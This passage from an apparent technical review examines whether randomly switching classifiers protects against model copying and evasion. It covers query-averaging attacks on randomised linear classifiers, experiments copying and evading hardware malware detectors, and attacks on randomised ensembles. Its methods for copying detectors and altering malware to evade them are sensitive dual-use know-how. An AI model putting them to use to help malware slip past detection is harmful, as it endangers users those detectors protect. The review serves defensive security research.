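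Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang then attacked their own defence with two algorithms that place their queries close to the boundary, and both attacks failed. One algorithm was the version-space method behind the 900-query figure, which they invented and described in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*. The other was Chen and colleagues' noise-tolerant method.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose μ and the input x both have length 1, and the weights vary around μ with standard deviation σ in every direction. Then w·x follows a bell curve centred on μ·x, and the answer differs from that of the mean classifier with probability

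Φ(−|μ·x|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The quantity |μ·x| is the input's distance from the mean classifier's boundary. The table gives values for 64 features and σ = 0.125, with the number of repeats that Hoeffding's inequality requires to find the majority's answer with 95% confidence.

| Distance from boundary | Chance of departing from the mean classifier | Repeats needed |
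|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 15.9% | 13 |
| 0.01 | 46.8% | about 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 49.7% | about 147,000 |

A randomly placed input is typically about 0.125 from the boundary, so 13 repeats are enough. An input ten times closer needs about a hundred times as many. Active learners concentrate their queries near the boundary, where this defence makes the answers nearly random. A single wrong answer can also make the version-space method eliminate the right rule.

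To check this explanation, Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew 1,000 classifiers for each query that Chen and colleagues' method generated. On average, about half of them disagreed with a fixed reference classifier, and in some cases slightly more than half did. When more than half disagree, repeating the query more times makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. In the bell-curve model, however, the majority always agrees with μ, so disagreement rates above one half suggest that μ and the reference classifier differed slightly or that the sample was too small.

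### Averaging randomly placed queries

The attack that worked does not look for the boundary. The attacker draws m inputs uniformly at random from the sphere of vectors of length 1, records each answer y_i as +1 or −1, and computes the average

a = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_m x_m)/m.

The surrogate's weight vector is the average, a, divided by its length. Inputs with positive answers tend to lie on the same side of the boundary as μ. Multiplying the others by −1 moves most of them to that side, so the average leans towards μ. In directions perpendicular to μ, the inputs and the errors are symmetric and cancel out. Random errors therefore shorten the average without systematically turning it away from μ.

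The proof guarantees a geometric error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m = (15π)² · d · max(1, dσ̂²) · ln(2d/δ)/ε²

queries, where d is now the number of features and σ̂ is the attacker's upper estimate of σ. If the average comes out shorter than 1/(12dσ̂), the algorithm reports that the estimate was wrong. The paper advises the attacker to reduce σ̂ and try again, but its own proof implies that σ̂ was too small and should go up.

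For 64 features, σ̂ = 0.125, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 134 million queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report far fewer queries in their experiments, at most 10,000 for an error of about 0.1 and about 10 million for 0.001. They note that an attacker can divide the constant (15π)², about 2,221, by 100 or 1,000. The proof does not cover this reduction, but their reported counts appear to rely on it.

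A rougher calculation supports using a smaller constant. The average has a length of about 0.8/√(d(1 + dσ²)) in the direction of μ, while the random parts in all other directions add up to a length of about 1/√m. The geometric error is roughly the ratio of the two lengths, so

m ≈ (π/2) · d(1 + dσ²)/ε².

For the same example, this gives about 20,000 queries instead of 134 million. For an error of 0.001, it gives at least 16 million queries with ten features and at least 100 million with 64, so the reported 10 million looks too low except for datasets with few features.

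The defence's randomness enters the formula only through the factor 1 + dσ², which equals 2 in the example, so drawing a new classifier for every query only doubles the cost of averaging. The defence has a larger effect by ruling out searching along the boundary, where the cost grows with ln(1/ε), and leaving the attacker with averaging, where it grows with 1/ε². The price of a rough copy hardly changes. A geometric error of 0.1 still costs only about $2, and corresponds to an imitation error of about 3% against the majority rule if inputs are spread evenly in all directions. But a geometric error of 10^(−4), which cost nine cents without the defence, would take about 20 billion queries and $2 million.

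The proof assumes that the weights vary equally in every direction, but the defence can learn a distribution whose spread differs by direction. The average can then point slightly away from μ, and more queries would not correct this. An attacker could avoid this error by fitting a model of the vote share that allows for unequal spreads.

Detection is another obstacle. Miller, Hu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study*, argue that randomly drawn queries look nothing like legitimate inputs and are easy to spot, even if the attacker spreads them over many bots that send as few as ten queries each. They were criticising Tramèr and colleagues' attacks, but the same argument applies to averaging. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that boundary-seeking queries, from both of the algorithms they used, also differed statistically from natural data on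 three datasets. They warn, however, that some legitimate customers may need to send unusual inputs too, so a service cannot simply refuse them. An attacker who has natural inputs could fit the vote share to the answers on those instead, because Kearns and Schapire's guarantees do not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

### Fixing the choice for each input

A defender can always use the same classifier for the same input, so that sending a message 185 times reveals no more than sending it once. For example, the defender could use a secret key to compute a hash of each message and choose the filter based on that hash. The hash is a number that nobody can predict without the key.

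But the target is now a fixed rule, so the error floor in the strict sense is zero. Stored answers stay correct for any message that comes up again. For new messages, the selected filter still looks random to anyone without the key, so an attacker with realistic computing power can do no better than the old floor, which was 6% in the example. If the attacker knew both filters and the hash function, the earlier finite-class bound implies that the answers to about 9,300 random messages would be enough to identify a 128-bit key that reproduces the target with 99% accuracy. But with a secure hash, no known method of finding such a key is much faster than trying every key.

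The attacker can still estimate the vote share by querying near-copies of a message. Adding a harmless word changes the hash and may select a different filter, but each filter's answer usually stays the same. Eight optional changes give 256 versions of a message, more than the 185 needed to estimate a vote share within 0.1. The result is an average over the versions, so it can mislead when a filter classifies some versions differently from others. The averaging attack on linear classifiers needs no change because it never relied on repeating an input.

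The defender could respond by rounding the features before computing the hash, so that similar messages get the same filter. This divides the messages into cells, each assigned one filter. If the cells are small, the attacker can move a message into a neighbouring cell by changing it slightly more, and if they are large, the assignment of filters to cells is easy to learn. For example, an attacker who has already copied both filters needs only 100 queries to learn the assignment for 100 cells, because one message on which the filters disagree is enough to show which filter a cell uses.

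Fixing the choice also gives up a benefit of random switching. A disputed message that passes once will pass every time, so a spammer can send it to every mailbox that uses the same key. With a fresh draw for each delivery, the filter would block some of the copies.

### Changing the pool over time

A defender can also replace the pool from time to time, so that the attacker's old answers describe classifiers no longer in use. Colbaugh and colleagues did not test this, because their two spam filters alternated at random but never changed. On altered spam, the pair had 86.8% accuracy and a single filter had 66.1%. A poor surrogate does not explain the difference, because the researchers computed the attacks from the filters themselves.

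The benefit of replacing the pool depends on how much the majority rule changes. If the attacker has an exact copy of the old pool's majority rule, the copy's imitation error against fresh answers from the new pool is at most the new pool's floor plus the rate at which the old and new majority rules disagree. As with two classifiers in one pool, that rate is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates, so here too, more accurate rules limit how much replacement can add.

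Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' 2014 defence replaces the classifier as often as possible, once per query. Averaging still works because every classifier comes from the same distribution, with a fixed mean. Training a new pool on the same data and features may also leave the majority rule almost unchanged. The answers an attacker has already collected become misleading only if the defender changes the majority rule, for example by training on different features, and that change may reduce accuracy.

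If each new pool did make the old answers worthless, replacing pools would limit how many queries the attacker could use. In the example with 64 features, again assuming evenly spread inputs, the averaging attack could reduce its imitation error against the majority rule only to about 4.5% if a pool lasted for 10,000 of the attacker's queries, and to about 13% if it lasted for 1,000. But a defender who can't tell which queries are the attacker's has to replace pools on a schedule, and an attacker with many accounts may be able to send thousands of queries before the next change.

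## What happened when randomised malware detectors were attacked?

The hardware malware detectors introduced earlier can measure the mix of instructions a program executes, how far apart its memory accesses are, and how often it takes a branch. They make a new decision every few thousand instructions. They add so little overhead that they can stay on all the time, whereas some methods of monitoring a program closely in software slow it tenfold. Intel's Threat Detection Technology works on this principle, and Microsoft has used it to look for ransomware, according to *Stochastic-HMDs*.

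An attacker can buy a machine with the same detector as the victim's. Queries on that machine use only processor time, and no service provider is watching for suspicious ones, so the attacker can send far more queries than they could to an online classifier.

RHMD switches between several detectors, and Stochastic-HMDs lower the voltage of a single one. The theory offered for both designs rests on the misread inequality, but their papers also report experiments, which have to be judged separately.

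### Copying fixed detectors

Khasawneh and colleagues first attacked detectors without randomness. They collected 3,000 malicious Windows programs and 554 ordinary ones, including browsers, text editors and benchmarks. They trained the target detectors on 60% of the programs and the surrogates on another 20%, then measured how often surrogates and targets agreed on the last 20%, about 600 malicious programs and 110 ordinary ones. They recorded each program's activity in a virtual machine until it had made 5,000 system calls or executed 15 million instructions.

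The targets were logistic regressions and small neural networks, each using either instructions, memory accesses or processor events as features. The attacker did not know which features a target used, how many instructions it observed before each decision, or which algorithm had produced it. But the attacker had a list of candidate features that included the right ones.

Wrong guesses about the target's window length or features made the surrogates worse, so the attacker could find the right ones by comparing surrogates. For a target that decided every 10,000 instructions, the researchers trained surrogates with windows of 5,000 to 19,000 instructions, and agreement was highest at 10,000. Comparing feature sets also identified the right features. With the right window and features, some surrogates made no errors on the test programs.

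Neural networks copied the logistic regressions with an imitation error below 1% for all three feature sets, and copied other neural networks slightly less well. Logistic regression could not reproduce a neural network's curved boundary, so its copies had the kind of approximation error described earlier.

The researchers then changed the behaviour of malware to make it look ordinary. Random changes did not help, but changes planned on the surrogate worked almost as well as changes planned on the target itself. Most malware evaded the logistic regression when modified to run about 10% longer, and modest changes got malware past the neural network about 80% of the time. The study assumes that attackers care about speed. Malware that could run arbitrarily slowly could evade any detector of this kind.

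### Seven rounds of retraining

Khasawneh and colleagues found that adding the altered malware to the training data did not work as a defence for logistic regression. As the share of altered samples in the malware training data rose to 25%, the detector caught more altered malware but missed more of the original malware, because no straight boundary could separate both from ordinary programs.

A neural network retrained on the altered malware learned to catch it without losing accuracy on anything else. But the researchers could copy the retrained network and evade it again. They repeated this, adding the malware from all earlier rounds to the training data each time. Every new detector caught the previous round's malware but missed the next round's. After seven rounds, training failed because the network could no longer separate malicious from ordinary programs.

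Khasawneh and colleagues give two possible reasons. Either the altered malware had become too similar to ordinary programs in the measured features, or the network was too simple to learn the boundary it now needed. A larger network would help only in the second case. Each round also made the malware slower, and they note that some attackers might not accept this.

### Pools of two, three and six detectors

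RHMD was meant to end this cycle by choosing at random from a pool of detectors, each equally likely to be chosen. The smallest pool had two detectors with different features, and the next had three. The largest had six, one for each combination of three feature sets and two window lengths (5,000 and 10,000).

Khasawneh and colleagues trained surrogates on each feature set separately and on all of a pool's features together. Imitation became harder as the pool grew more diverse, and imitation error reached about 25% for six detectors. Malware altered using these surrogates mostly failed to evade the pools. Adding a three-detector version to a small open-source processor design increased the design's area by 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%.

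The surrogates for the pools were logistic regressions, decision trees and support vector machines. The researchers did not report trying a neural network, although it had been the best surrogate for fixed detectors. The majority rule reaches the error floor, but a logistic regression usually can't represent it, so some of the 25% may be due to the choice of surrogate.

It also matters whether the attacker sees the detector's decision on each window or only its verdict on the whole program. Khasawneh and colleagues accept that each decision is not very accurate, and they judge a program by averaging decisions over many windows, which removes much of the randomness. Suppose each window of a program has a 60% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. A single window then goes unflagged 40% of the time, but a majority vote over 100 windows fails to flag the program only about 2%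 of the time. The longest recordings contain 1,500 windows of 10,000 instructions, enough to make such a verdict almost certain.

An attacker who sees only the final verdict may therefore face a nearly fixed rule, while one who sees every decision gets hundreds of random answers from a single run.

### Randomness from a lower voltage

*Stochastic-HMDs* gets its randomness from a single detector. A processor allows a fixed time for each operation, but signals travel more slowly at lower supply voltages. If the voltage is slightly too low, some multiplications do not finish in time and produce wrong bits.

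The researchers checked this on an Intel processor. When they repeated a multiplication at low voltage, the errors appeared in different places, though never in the sign. Additions and subtractions showed no faults. The method needs no retraining and saves about 15% of the detector's power. But chips differ, and faults also depend on temperature, so each device needs its own calibration.

The security tests used 3,000 malicious and 600 ordinary programs. A simulated fault rate of 10% lowered the detector's accuracy by about two percentage points from 92.7%. The researchers trained surrogates on the defender's training programs or on a separate set, then used the surrogates to plan changes to malware. "Evasion" in the table is the share of altered malware that got past the target detector.

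| Surrogate | Training programs | Agreement with fixed target | Agreement with faulty target | Evasion of fixed target | Evasion of faulty target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Defender's | 99% | 86% | 84% | 5.9% |
| Neural network | Separate | 99% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | Defender's | 92% | 76% | 72% | 9.7% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92% | 71% | 70.5% | 4.3% |
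| Decision tree | Defender's | 92% | 70% | 33% | 6.2% |
| Decision tree | Separate | 92% | 68% | 31.3% | 5.8% |

Randomness can explain only part of the large falls in agreement. As shown earlier, the error floor can't exceed the target's own error rate, which was about 9% here. The neural-network surrogates had imitation errors of 14% and 24.5%, so at least roughly 5 and 15 points came from poor learning.

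A surrogate that labelled every program malicious would have agreed with the detector about as often as most of these surrogates did. The fixed detector caught 92.6% of malware and flagged 7% of ordinary programs. With five malicious programs for every ordinary one, it labelled about 78% of programs malicious, which is also how often such a surrogate would have agreed with it. (The detector's reported precision suggests a slightly more even test set, which would make the figure 74%.) A two-point loss of accuracy changes that rate only a little. The 75.5% agreement is therefore weak evidence that the detector is hard to imitate, since better training could probably have raised it.

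The evasion results are also odd. The fixed detector missed 7.4% of unaltered malware, but in most rows the faulty detector missed a smaller share of the malware that had been altered to avoid detection. If the two rates cover comparable programs, most of these attackers would have evaded detection more often by leaving the malware unaltered. The researchers may have altered only malware that the detector had already caught, or the surrogates may have been so poor that the planned changes made the malware easier to detect.

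In a direct comparison, the faulty detector caught more than 53% of the altered malware that a six-member RHMD pool missed, and its accuracy on unaltered programs was less than two points lower. The comparison also suggests that the rebuilt pool's error floor was no more than about 9%. The 25% that Khasawneh and colleagues measured may refer to decisions on single windows, where their detectors were less accurate and the floor could have been higher.

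The two papers' hardware overheads are hard to compare because they use different baselines. In the *Stochastic-HMDs* preprint, an RHMD pool of two neural networks used about three times as much programmable logic as one detector, and a pool of four used nearly five times as much. The earlier 1.72% figure is for three detectors relative to a whole processor core.

### Simulated faults and a borrowed proof

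The security tests simulated a fault rate of 10%. This is ten thousand times higher than the rate the preprint measured on the real processor at the largest voltage cut in its table of fault rates, which was one fault in 100,000 multiplications. The researchers report that heavy undervolting crashed the whole system, and that even at low fault rates they could not tell whether faults arose in calculations or in memory. They therefore used the real processor to measure memory, speed and power, but not security. The later conference version examines the faults more closely, but its attacks are also simulations.

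*Silent Blindness* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for a hardware test. The study simulated more than 450,000 faults in hardware malware detectors, in both their logic and their stored numbers. The worst single fault in one decision tree cut the share of malware it caught from 97.0% to 36.9%, and a single wrong bit in one linear detector cut it to zero. In the four-counter detectors tested, combining ten equally weighted votes prevented any single fault from lowering detection by five points or more. The simulated faults were permanent, whereas those from undervolting come and go, and the study did not retest *Stochastic-HMDs*. But it shows that the damage depends heavily on which part of a detector fails, so an average fault rate is not enough to predict it.

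The preprint's theoretical argument reuses RHMD's theorem almost word for word, treating runs of the faulty network as the members of the pool. Besides repeating the reversed bound, it violates the theorem's assumption that the defender learned each member from an efficiently learnable class, since the members here come from random faults in one trained network. The correct formula for the floor still applies, because it uses only the vote share.

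The preprint's example of an attacker error between 35% and 45% also assumes a 0.7-volt supply, 0.48 volts below normal. On the processor tested, faults began about 0.1 volts below normal. The conference version leaves out the theoretical section.

### Attacks the experiments left out

Neither study reports running a program repeatedly and averaging the detector's answers, though an attacker with their own machine could easily do so. At two billion instructions per second, executing 15 million instructions takes less than a hundredth of a second, so the 266 repeats that would identify a vote share exactly in an evenly mixed pool of six would take about two seconds of processor time.

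Repeated queries are most useful if the program's measured activity stays the same. *HPCCFA* (2026), a paper on checking how programs execute, reports that counts of completed instructions and taken branches repeat exactly when the same code runs again, but cache hits and misses can vary. *Stochastic-HMDs* confirmed that its instruction recordings were identical between runs, so an attacker could have attributed any change in the answer to the detector. Even without estimating vote shares, taking the most common answer for each program would have removed much of the noise from the surrogate's training labels.

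In both studies the attackers could use all the features of an RHMD pool, and the *Stochastic-HMDs* preprint assumes that they also know the neural network's structure. But the surrogates were trained to give one answer per input, and nobody tried to reconstruct the pool's members or the distribution of faults.

Khasawneh and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the base detectors exactly can change the malware until it evades all of them, although the malware then runs much more slowly. They place this case outside their threat model. Their experiments on fixed detectors make that exclusion harder to defend, because simple comparisons were enough to reveal a target's features and window length. They suggest keeping a large collection of possible detectors and using a different random subset at different times, but leave this to future work.

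Knowing the pool would not help an attacker in the same way against *Stochastic-HMDs*, but controlling the voltage would. The researchers acknowledge that an adversary who controls the supply could turn the defence off, and they propose reserving that control for the detector. This protection must also hold on machines that attackers own, because anyone who restored the normal voltage on their own machine could train a surrogate on the fixed network's answers, which surrogates matched 99% of the time. The surrogate's error against fresh faulty answers would still have a floor, but it would avoid the poor learning seen in the experiments.

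The RHMD team later revisited how to choose the probability of using each detector in *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion* (Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022). *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) describes a version of RHMD that treats switching as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first, without knowing which type of attacker will respond. Instead of using every detector equally often, this version aims to choose probabilities that work well against both altered and unaltered malware. Better probabilities can improve detection, but they don't stop an attacker from estimating vote shares.

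### Can processor activity reveal malware at all?

All these results assume that low-level activity is a good sign of malware. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, argue that it isn't. Performance counters are built-in units that count processor events, and a processor can usually track only four or six kinds at once. The researchers point out that ransomware and a privacy tool may both encrypt files, and that the counters don't record who holds the key, which is the difference between the two.

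Zhou and colleagues ran 962 malicious and 962 benign programs on ordinary computers, without a virtual machine, and recorded each program 32 times. Some earlier studies had put recordings of the same program in both the training and the test data. Zhou's team compared that method with testing only on programs absent from the training data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

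| Classifier | Same programs, one split | New programs, one split | Same programs, average of 1,000 rounds | New programs, average of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |

The neural network's collapse in a single split was not typical. Over 1,000 rounds of testing, new programs made the scores more variable but barely lowered the average. The case against counters therefore rests more on the modest scores under both ways of dividing the data than on how earlier studies divided theirs.

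False alarms are the more serious practical problem. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their best detector would flag 198 of the 1,323 executable files in a standard Windows installation. They calculated this from the share of alarms that are false instead of the share of ordinary programs that raise alarms. The error makes little difference, because the random forest's results imply a false-alarm rate of about 14.5%, or 192 files. They also tested a text editor with ransomware added, and five of their six classifiers missed it completely. *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2021), by the same group, restates their conclusion.

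Other researchers disagree. *Accurate and Robust Malware Detection* (2021) reports that counters allowed early detection with few false alarms, and that robust training made its classifier up to 50 times less vulnerable to attacks. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues cite both the Boston University group's doubts and a 2022 article by Konstantinou and colleagues whose title says that such detectors "actually work". Commercial use shows that companies find the signals useful, but a product can combine them with other evidence.

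The 2018 criticism applies only partly to RHMD. Zhou and colleagues list it among the flawed studies because it used a recording tool and a virtual machine and did not test on every program in turn. But RHMD kept training and test programs separate, and its proposed hardware reads instructions directly instead of relying on a few general counters. *Stochastic-HMDs* avoided performance counters because other work had found them unreliable for security. But neither study measured imitation on a working device. The objection that harmful and harmless programs can do the same things also applies to instruction counts.

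The dispute also affects how to interpret a high imitation error, because a less accurate detector can have a higher minimum imitation error. If processor activity is a poor sign of malware, randomised detectors may be difficult to imitate partly because they are often wrong.

Later attacks on detectors that use counters don't settle how well randomisation works. In *Beyond Conventional Defenses* (2024), He, Homayoun and Sayadi report a 100% success rate, but they altered the recorded counter values instead of a running program's behaviour, so their attacker must be able to tamper with the measurements before they reach the detector. Retraining on altered examples raised the best detector's detection rate to 96.1%. Their defence chooses between models according to speed, memory and accuracy, and they did not test whether an attacker could imitate a pool of models that switches at random.

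## Does a high imitation error prevent evasion?

Imitation error is an average over ordinary inputs, but an evader only needs the surrogate to match the classifier on the few inputs they design. A spammer whose copy of a filter disagrees with it on a quarter of all mail may still write a message that both let through. Conversely, a copy that matches the filter on 99% of ordinary mail can be wrong about every message the spammer uses it to design.

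### From ordinary inputs to designed ones

The earlier bound for an attacker who samples from the wrong mix of mail also applies to designed inputs. If no input is more than B times as likely among the designed inputs as in normal use, the surrogate and target disagree on designed inputs with probability at most B times the imitation error, because no input's weight in the average grows more than B-fold. With an imitation error of 0.01 and B = 50, the bound is 0.5, which is reached if half of the designed messages fall in the 1% of mail on which the surrogate and target differ. At B = 100 the bound is 1, so it no longer limits the disagreement. An evader's B can easily exceed 100, because an altered message may be one that ordinary customers almost never send.

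This bound is useful to the attacker but not to the defender. Designed inputs pass the surrogate, so they also pass the target wherever the two models agree. A small imitation error and a small B therefore guarantee a minimum rate of transfer.

A high imitation error alone does not guarantee that the surrogate and the defended classifier will disagree on the inputs an attacker designs. If every input were at least b times as likely among designed inputs as in normal use, disagreement on designed inputs would be at least b times the imitation error. But an attacker can avoid whole regions of inputs, which makes b, and therefore this lower bound, zero.

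### When a crude copy is enough

An attacker may need to know little about a linear filter to evade it. Let θ be the angle between the surrogate's weights and the target's. If the attacker moves a message a distance r in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, the message moves r·cos θ towards the target's boundary. The attacker must therefore move it 1/cos θ times as far as someone who knows the target exactly. The table assumes inputs spread evenly in all directions and boundaries through the origin.

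| Angle θ | Imitation error | Distance needed, relative to a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 39° | 22% | 1.3 |
| 60° | 33% | 2.0 |
| 80° | 44% | 5.8 |

An attacker can still use a surrogate that disagrees with the defended classifier on a third of inputs to find changes that help evade it. The error only means that the attacker has to make larger changes, which matters if they would spoil the message.

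Sethi and colleagues tested crude copies on ten datasets, training a linear surrogate on 1,000 of the target's answers for each. On the Qsar dataset, the surrogate matched the true labels 42% of the time and the target matched them 87%, so the two must have disagreed on at least roughly 45% of the data. Yet 99% of the inputs planned with the surrogate evaded the target.

The surrogate contributed little to that result, because 99% of the probes sent near known legitimate examples had also passed. Across the ten datasets, an attack that used only such examples and no surrogate succeeded 97.7% of the time against linear targets, compared with 91.2% for the attack with a surrogate. Both figures count every input that passes, even if it would no longer be useful to the attacker. The linear surrogate was less reliable against nonlinear targets. In 5 of 40 combinations of dataset and classifier,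 fewer than half of the planned inputs passed, and only 11% passed against a decision tree for spam.

Jagielski and colleagues report that altered images made using their extracted models fooled the target models every time. Attacks tend to transfer better as the two models become more similar, but similarity on ordinary inputs is only a rough guide to how well they will transfer.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, offer a theory of what matters instead. They study attackers who never query the target and use other models trained for the same task as surrogates. Designing an input is then a learning problem in which the surrogates are the training data, and an input that fools only those surrogates has overfitted. Their upper bound on the attacker's expected loss against the target has three parts:

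- the loss on the surrogates at hand;
- a penalty for sharpness, which is high if a slight change to the designed input would make it fail;
- a penalty for differences between the surrogates and the target, counting only differences that affect the attack.

The bound does not include average disagreement on ordinary inputs. Two accurate image classifiers with different architectures may agree on most photographs and still have different weaknesses. An attack based on the theory, which uses surrogates with varied weaknesses, had higher success rates than 23 earlier methods on two image datasets. But an attacker who can't inspect the target can't calculate the guarantee in advance, because the last part of the bound depends on the target.

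### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Vorobeychik and Li went beyond imitation error to model the attack itself. Their defender switches between two classifiers, using h₁ with probability p and h₂ otherwise. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one of the two and designs a single input that it misjudges. If the defender draws that classifier, the attack succeeds. If the defender draws the other one, it succeeds with probability 1 − Δ. The overall chances are

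- p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − (1 − p)Δ for an attack on h₁;
- (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) = 1 − pΔ for an attack on h₂.

The attacker's best strategy is to attack the classifier the defender uses more often, which succeeds with probability 1 − Δ·min(p, 1 − p). In this model, the attacker's failure rate therefore equals the lower bound on imitation error for two classifiers. The defender does best by using the two classifiers equally often, whatever their accuracies, and this reduces the attacker's success probability to 1 − Δ/2.

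With Δ = 0.3, that is 0.85. Accurate classifiers disagree less, so they also provide less protection here. With Δ at most 0.04, the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li call it unreasonable to choose two arbitrary classifiers only because they differ as much as possible, and they take the result as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow.

The model also applies a Δ measured on ordinary inputs to designed ones. This affects the 0.85, although Vorobeychik and Li say in a footnote that it makes no difference to their analysis. The disagreement on designed inputs could be anywhere from zero to the smaller of BΔ and 1. Applying the same Δ can also affect the choice of an even mix if attacks transfer better in one direction than in the other. Suppose attacks on h₁ fail against h₂ 60% of the time, while attacks on h₂ fail against h₁ only 20% of the time.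 With an even mix, the better attack succeeds 90% of the time, but using h₁ for 75% of decisions reduces this to 85%.

An indiscriminate attacker tampers with a broad class of inputs and can't hand-pick one. In the simpler of Vorobeychik and Li's two versions, an attack on h_i spoils a share f_i of all inputs whichever classifier the defender draws. On the rest, the classifiers make their usual errors, ε₁ and ε₂. The defender's total error is

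f_i + (1 − f_i)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

If both attacks spoil 40% of inputs and the two classifiers' usual error rates are 20% and 10%, switching evenly between them gives a 49% error rate, compared with 46% for the better classifier alone. Switching does not help here because it does not make the attack less effective.

The exception is when switching leads the attacker to choose the weaker attack. Suppose attacking h₁ spoils only 30% of inputs and attacking h₂ spoils 40%. If the defender uses h₂ alone, an attacker who always targets the best-fitting classifier will attack h₂, for a total error of 46%. If the defender mixes the two evenly, Vorobeychik and Li assume that this attacker targets h₁, and the error falls to 40.5%. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack does more damage, the better classifier alone is always best. In their second version, the attacker can partly tell which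 inputs the defender classifies correctly. This strengthens the case for mixing, but the better classifier alone is still often the best choice.

### Ten decisions or ten attempts

An attack that succeeds 85% of the time may still fail if it has to get past the defender repeatedly. Under the targeted model, malware survives ten decisions about the same input with probability about 0.70. With probability 0.7 the input fools both classifiers and passes every time. With probability 0.3 it fools only one, and the defender would have to draw that one ten times in a row, which happens about once in a thousand tries. If the ten decisions were independent, the malware would survive them all with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20.

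The figure of 0.20 would be right for ten separately designed inputs that transfer independently. If the defender draws one classifier and keeps it for all ten decisions on the same input, the chance that all ten attempts succeed stays at 0.85. The average success rate per decision is the same in all three cases, so a defender can't work out the protection over time from that rate alone.

Many attackers need only one success, so they benefit from repeated attempts against a randomised classifier. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls this the "nag factor". If the classifier judges an input correctly with probability p, independently each time, it withstands N attempts with probability p^N. At p = 0.5, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating an input doesn't help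 against a fixed classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that add random noise to the input. One defence, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, became less robust than a version that always used the same noise as the number of attempts grew. They also argue that such defences do not get their strength from randomness, since fixed versions resisted carefully designed attacks about as well. A defence that removes noise with a diffusion model fits this argument less well. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern, though alternating between three patterns brought accuracy back to 88%.

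Designers of newer defences account for repeated queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes distorting the scores a model returns. It rejects a randomised version of this method because an attacker could repeat a query until the model returned two different values, then learn from the larger one.

### Inputs that fool every member

Vorobeychik and Li mention a stronger attacker who finds an input that every classifier in the pool misclassifies. Such an input evades the defense whatever the switching probabilities, but they leave open how hard it is to find.

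An attacker can evade a defended classifier even when every surrogate has a high imitation error. For example, suppose a defender uses two filters equally often, one that blocks a message if its first feature is positive and one that blocks it if its second feature is positive. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the filters disagree half the time, so every surrogate has an imitation error of at least 25%. The attacker wants to disguise a message at (1, 1), which both filters block. A change of length just over 1 gets the message past one filter, so it passes half the time. A change of length just over √2, about 1.41, gets it past both, so it always passes.

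If the filters were more alike, the extra distance would be smaller. It can also be zero if the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately. In the example, fooling one filter takes a change of slightly more than 1 to one feature, and changing both features by that amount fools both filters.

But switching does help between lengths of 1 and 1.41. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) uses a similar example to argue for randomised classifiers. In it, an attacker can always fool either of two fixed classifiers, but any attack on a random choice between them fails half the time. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its model of the attacker, a random mixture can outperform any given fixed classifier. It also proposes building a mixture from two networks. The first is trained on inputs altered to fool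 it, which is called adversarial training. The second is trained on altered inputs that fool the first, and the defender switches between the two.

The mixture did well in tests until Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, designed an attack for targets that switch between classifiers. The earlier tests used attacks that searched for the input change that most increased the pool's average loss, a measure of how wrong the members' scores are. For linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that each step of this search is equivalent to attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the pool.

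In the example with two filters, suppose the attacker may change the message by a length of 1.1. The average loss rises most along the diagonal, but a diagonal step lowers each feature by only 0.78, so both filters still block the message. A step of the same length along one feature would have gotten past one filter. So the earlier tests could miss a successful attack and make the pool look stronger than it was.

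Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the pool's average accuracy. For two-class linear classifiers, they prove that if every member classifies the original input correctly and some permitted change fools at least one of them, ARC will find such a change, though it may not find the best one. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence for those is experimental. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under attack, averaged over the random choice of network.

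| Images | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, earlier attack | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| Large photo collection (ImageNet) | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The pair did worse than the single network on every dataset when attacked with ARC, which suited the defence, although it had appeared to do better on every dataset under a less suitable attack. The comparison could have favoured the single network, which faced a standard attack instead of ARC. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC throughout and varied the switching probability, the pair did best using only its first network.

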